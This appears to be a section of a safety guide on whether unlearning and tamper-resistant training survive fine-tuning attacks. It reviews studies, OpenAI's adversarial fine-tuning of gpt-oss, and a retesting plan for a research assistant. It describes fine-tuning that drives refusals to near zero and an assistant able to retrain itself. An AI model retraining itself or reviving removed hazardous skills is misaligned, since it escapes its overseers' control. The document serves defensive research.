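The step size is $\eta$, and $g_a$ is the gradient from the attacker's data. $\Pi$ keeps only the part of that gradient that points in directions affecting the forbidden skill, and the vertical bars measure its length. $L$ is the most the score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The last term shrinks with the square of the step size, so it hardly matters when the step is very small. Apart from that term, the possible gain is the step size times $L$ times the length of the projected gradient, and the model's present score doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

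In a simplified version of their example, the forbidden score is the product of two weights, $w$ and $u$, and unlearning has set $w$ to zero, so the score is zero whatever $u$ is. If an attacker then trains the model towards a score of 1, the first step raises $w$ to $\eta u$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the score to $\eta u^2$. With a step size of 0.1, a model with $u = 1$ now scores 0.1 and a model with $u = 0.1$ scores 0.001, although both scored zero before the attack.

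The bound is a maximum, so a large gradient allows fast learning but doesn't guarantee it. It covers only a single training step, whereas attackers take hundreds. It also assumes that the directions affecting the forbidden skill can be separated from the rest.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a two-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on facts about 20 invented authors. They used several unlearning methods to suppress 80 facts about these authors, then trained every version in the same way on 160 other facts about the same authors. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake.

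| Method | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.112 | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| RMU | 0.032 | 0.257 | 0.225 |

RMU started with the lower score, gained slightly more, and still finished lower. The difference in gains is small enough to be noise in a single run, but RMU's low starting score clearly did not stop it from learning. The facts were new to the model, so the experiment shows learning rather than relearning.

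Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested relearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model, so it appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when the skill to be removed was multiplication and division.

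### Sealing the gradients

Li, Wang and colleagues propose a defence that tries to weaken the gradients. It relies on gates, units in the network that control how much of a signal passes through. A gate's response is nearly flat when its input is very negative, so little of the gradient reaches the weights behind it. In their models, the slope of this response is 0.5 at an input of zero but only about −0.05 at −4.

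The method has three steps:

1. Briefly train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material, and note which gates' inputs rise most.
2. Discard the copy and return to the original weights.
3. Train the model to push the inputs of those gates below a negative threshold, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary ones.

The last step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,u-\tau)^2\right] + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

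where $u$ is now the input to a selected gate and $\tau$ is the threshold. The first and last terms are the usual forget and retain losses. The middle term, which is new, penalises a gate only while its input is above the threshold.

The table shows how well an attacker did after the same amount of training against each defence. The first three rows give extraction strength for the invented authors, and the last two give accuracy on the WMDP questions, with lower values better for the defender in every row.

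| Test | No defence | Best rival method | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, attacker uses different facts from the defender | 16.3% | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, attacker uses different facts | 90.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, attacker uses the same facts | 90.9% | 48.1% | 45.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, biology, different documents | 65.4% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, computer security, different documents | 43.8% | 31.1% | 30.2% |

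Gradient sealing usually ranked first or second, but the margins were often about a percentage point or less and came from single runs. On Qwen3.5-9B it helped a lot when the defender had guessed exactly which facts the attacker would use, but it didn't help otherwise, and a real developer won't know the attacker's data.

The biology result is much better than the undefended model's, but RMU did nearly as well. Other researchers quickly restored biology performance after RMU, which suggests that the attack Li, Wang and colleagues used, with one learning rate and 150 steps, was mild.

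It also isn't clear that the sealed models learn more slowly. In a closer study of a model with two billion parameters, the sealed model's extraction strength rose from 3.4% to 5.4% during the attack, while with a rival defence it rose only from 4.7% to 5.5%. The sealed model scored lower throughout, but mainly because it started lower. The average slope of its selected gates on the attacker's material fell from 0.40 to 0.31 with the defence, then rose to 0.37 during the attack. The sealed model used settings that had already done well against the same attack, while the rival methods used default settings.

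The method is attractive for a research assistant because the sealed models could still learn harmless things. After training on economics, three of them predicted new economics text almost as well as the undefended models. One of these was then attacked with the forbidden facts and reached 5.1%, compared with 6.5% for an undefended model with the same history, so some protection survived the economics training. The sycophancy group might try the method on biology alongside RMU, but it should not relax any other safeguard because of it.

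### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues found that a model relearned slowly if it started from random weights and only imitated the outputs of an unlearned one. The teacher passes on what it shows, and it no longer shows the forbidden skill. But training a new model from random weights is expensive, so they developed a method that damages the old weights only partly:

1. Unlearn the skill with a standard method. The result is the teacher.
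2. Copy the teacher, shrink all the weights in the copy and add random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher on ordinary text until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or runs out of training text.

The damage in the second step follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher survives. At $\alpha = 0$ the copy is undamaged, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is completely random. More damage makes the skill harder to relearn but takes longer to repair.

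At its strongest setting, the method produced models that resisted relearning as well as models retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% of the computing power that retraining needed, and Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01% of the training data. These results come from small models and the two artificial tasks, Korean and arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues had less success with hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, an existing open-weight model. Their method made biology and computer security harder to relearn, but the general exam score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training. The quality of the teacher also matters. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU had damaged the teacher's wanted skills and left more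 of the unwanted ones, and distilling from that teacher worked less well.

A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost. But the sycophancy group can't afford the remaining cost, even after saving 20 to 40% of the cost of training a capable model from scratch.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which developers try to make a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, often by simulating attacks during training. Papers proposing such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. But in tests by other researchers, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite.

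Later results mostly agree. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to the person asking. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while largely preserving the model's general ability.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four models, then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it began. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a similar harmfulness scale, against 0.528 for the model with no defence. One defence kept harmfulness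 below 0.07 on Zephyr-7B, but that defended model started with much lower general ability (0.425 compared with 0.664).

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defences failed because each one assumes a limited attacker. A defence may be designed to withstand only small changes to the model's weights, or a short simulated attack, and a longer attack exceeds those limits. The attacker can choose the number of training steps after the developer has chosen the defence and released the model. They therefore recommend running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison, which would also show the sycophancy group how much its unlearning had delayed an attack.

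PATCHER, a defence introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), is designed to simulate longer attacks without a huge amount of computation. Its developers train a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and record the total change in its weights. They then train the original to stay safe even with that change added, and reuse the same change for many training steps. After real attacks on a small model, 16 to 71% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the test, compared with 25 to 76% with ordinary safety training. The defence helped in every comparison, but a model that answers even 16% of harmful requests is not secure.

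These three studies measure compliance with harmful requests rather than lost knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports that, of several well-known methods for unlearning biology, some slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the attacker had tried enough rates. Data filtering still has the best record, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of further training.

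### Attacking a model before releasing it

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model extensively but not build an equally good one from scratch.

They began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, while its general ability held up. They then trained it separately in two hazardous domains:

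- For biology, they used reinforcement learning with a web browser and a mixture of public and internal biology data. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols, so that gpt-oss could practise finding them.
- For computer intrusion, they gave the model a command line, a browser and 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

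The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols and did worse than OpenAI's o3 on three of the company's four biology tests. The hacking scores hardly changed, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in either domain. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI found that other open-weight models already did about as well on most of the biology tests, and it released the original model.

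This is a much better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, but it still gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and Wallace and colleagues did not pre-train the model again on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also left out AI research because they judged that the model was far from dangerous there and that a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. A developer could not assume the same about a capable research assistant today.

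The hacking failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are general weaknesses, so further training to run better experiments could fix all of them and might also improve the model's hacking. A test that only adds hacking practice would not show how large that improvement might be.

### Who controls the weights

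A laboratory that doesn't release its assistant can store the weights on a few protected machines, require approval for every training run, and test the model again before using it. Suppressing a skill may then be good enough, if the rules hold and nobody steals the weights. But approved training can still revive the skill by accident or raise the model's general ability.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has less control. It can screen customers' data and repair the model afterwards, but Hossain and colleagues point out that attackers can design training data to get past the screening. A developer that has published the weights can't do either, so whether the ceiling holds depends entirely on what it did before release. It also can't recall the copies if somebody finds a better attack.

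The sycophancy assistant began as a public model, so anyone who wants its biology knowledge can download the original instead of stealing the unlearned version and restoring what was removed. Like the sandbox, the unlearning only limits what the group's own copy can do.

The assistant runs training jobs, so it has the software and skill to retrain models, possibly including itself. The group should therefore keep the assistant's weights on a machine that the training jobs can't reach, and have the job server accept only the small model. The group should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the assistant's weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and check that it still matches before each run.

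### When to test again

These events should prompt a new test in the sycophancy project:

- **The group fine-tunes the assistant on anything.** Even a few hundred harmless examples call for the accidental-revival test.
- **The group trains it to do better research.** The general-improvement test should then cover every hazardous domain, including AI research.
- **The group compresses the weights or merges them with another model's.** It should compare the biology scores before and after.
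- **The developer publishes a new version and the group adopts it.** The group has to unlearn the biology again and repeat all the tests.
- **The assistant gets a better scaffold, new tools or a larger budget.** Its weights are the same, but the elicitation results are out of date.
- **Researchers publish a stronger way to elicit or relearn skills.** The group should add it to the deliberate-retraining test.
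- **The assistant does something in a hazardous domain that the last test suggested it could not do.** The group should pause the project until it knows why.
- **The fingerprint changes unexpectedly, or somebody copies the weights.** The group should stop relying on the lower biology ceiling and use the one measured after fine-tuning.
- **The group wants to publish the assistant.** It then needs a worst-case test like OpenAI's, with a budget that matches a serious attacker's.

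Frequent testing will produce some false alarms. If the assistant's true success rate on biology tasks is 4%, it will solve seven or more of 100 fresh tasks about 11% of the time. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about two in three. After an alarm, the group should suspend the new version and run several hundred more tasks, rather than repeat the same 100 until the assistant passes.
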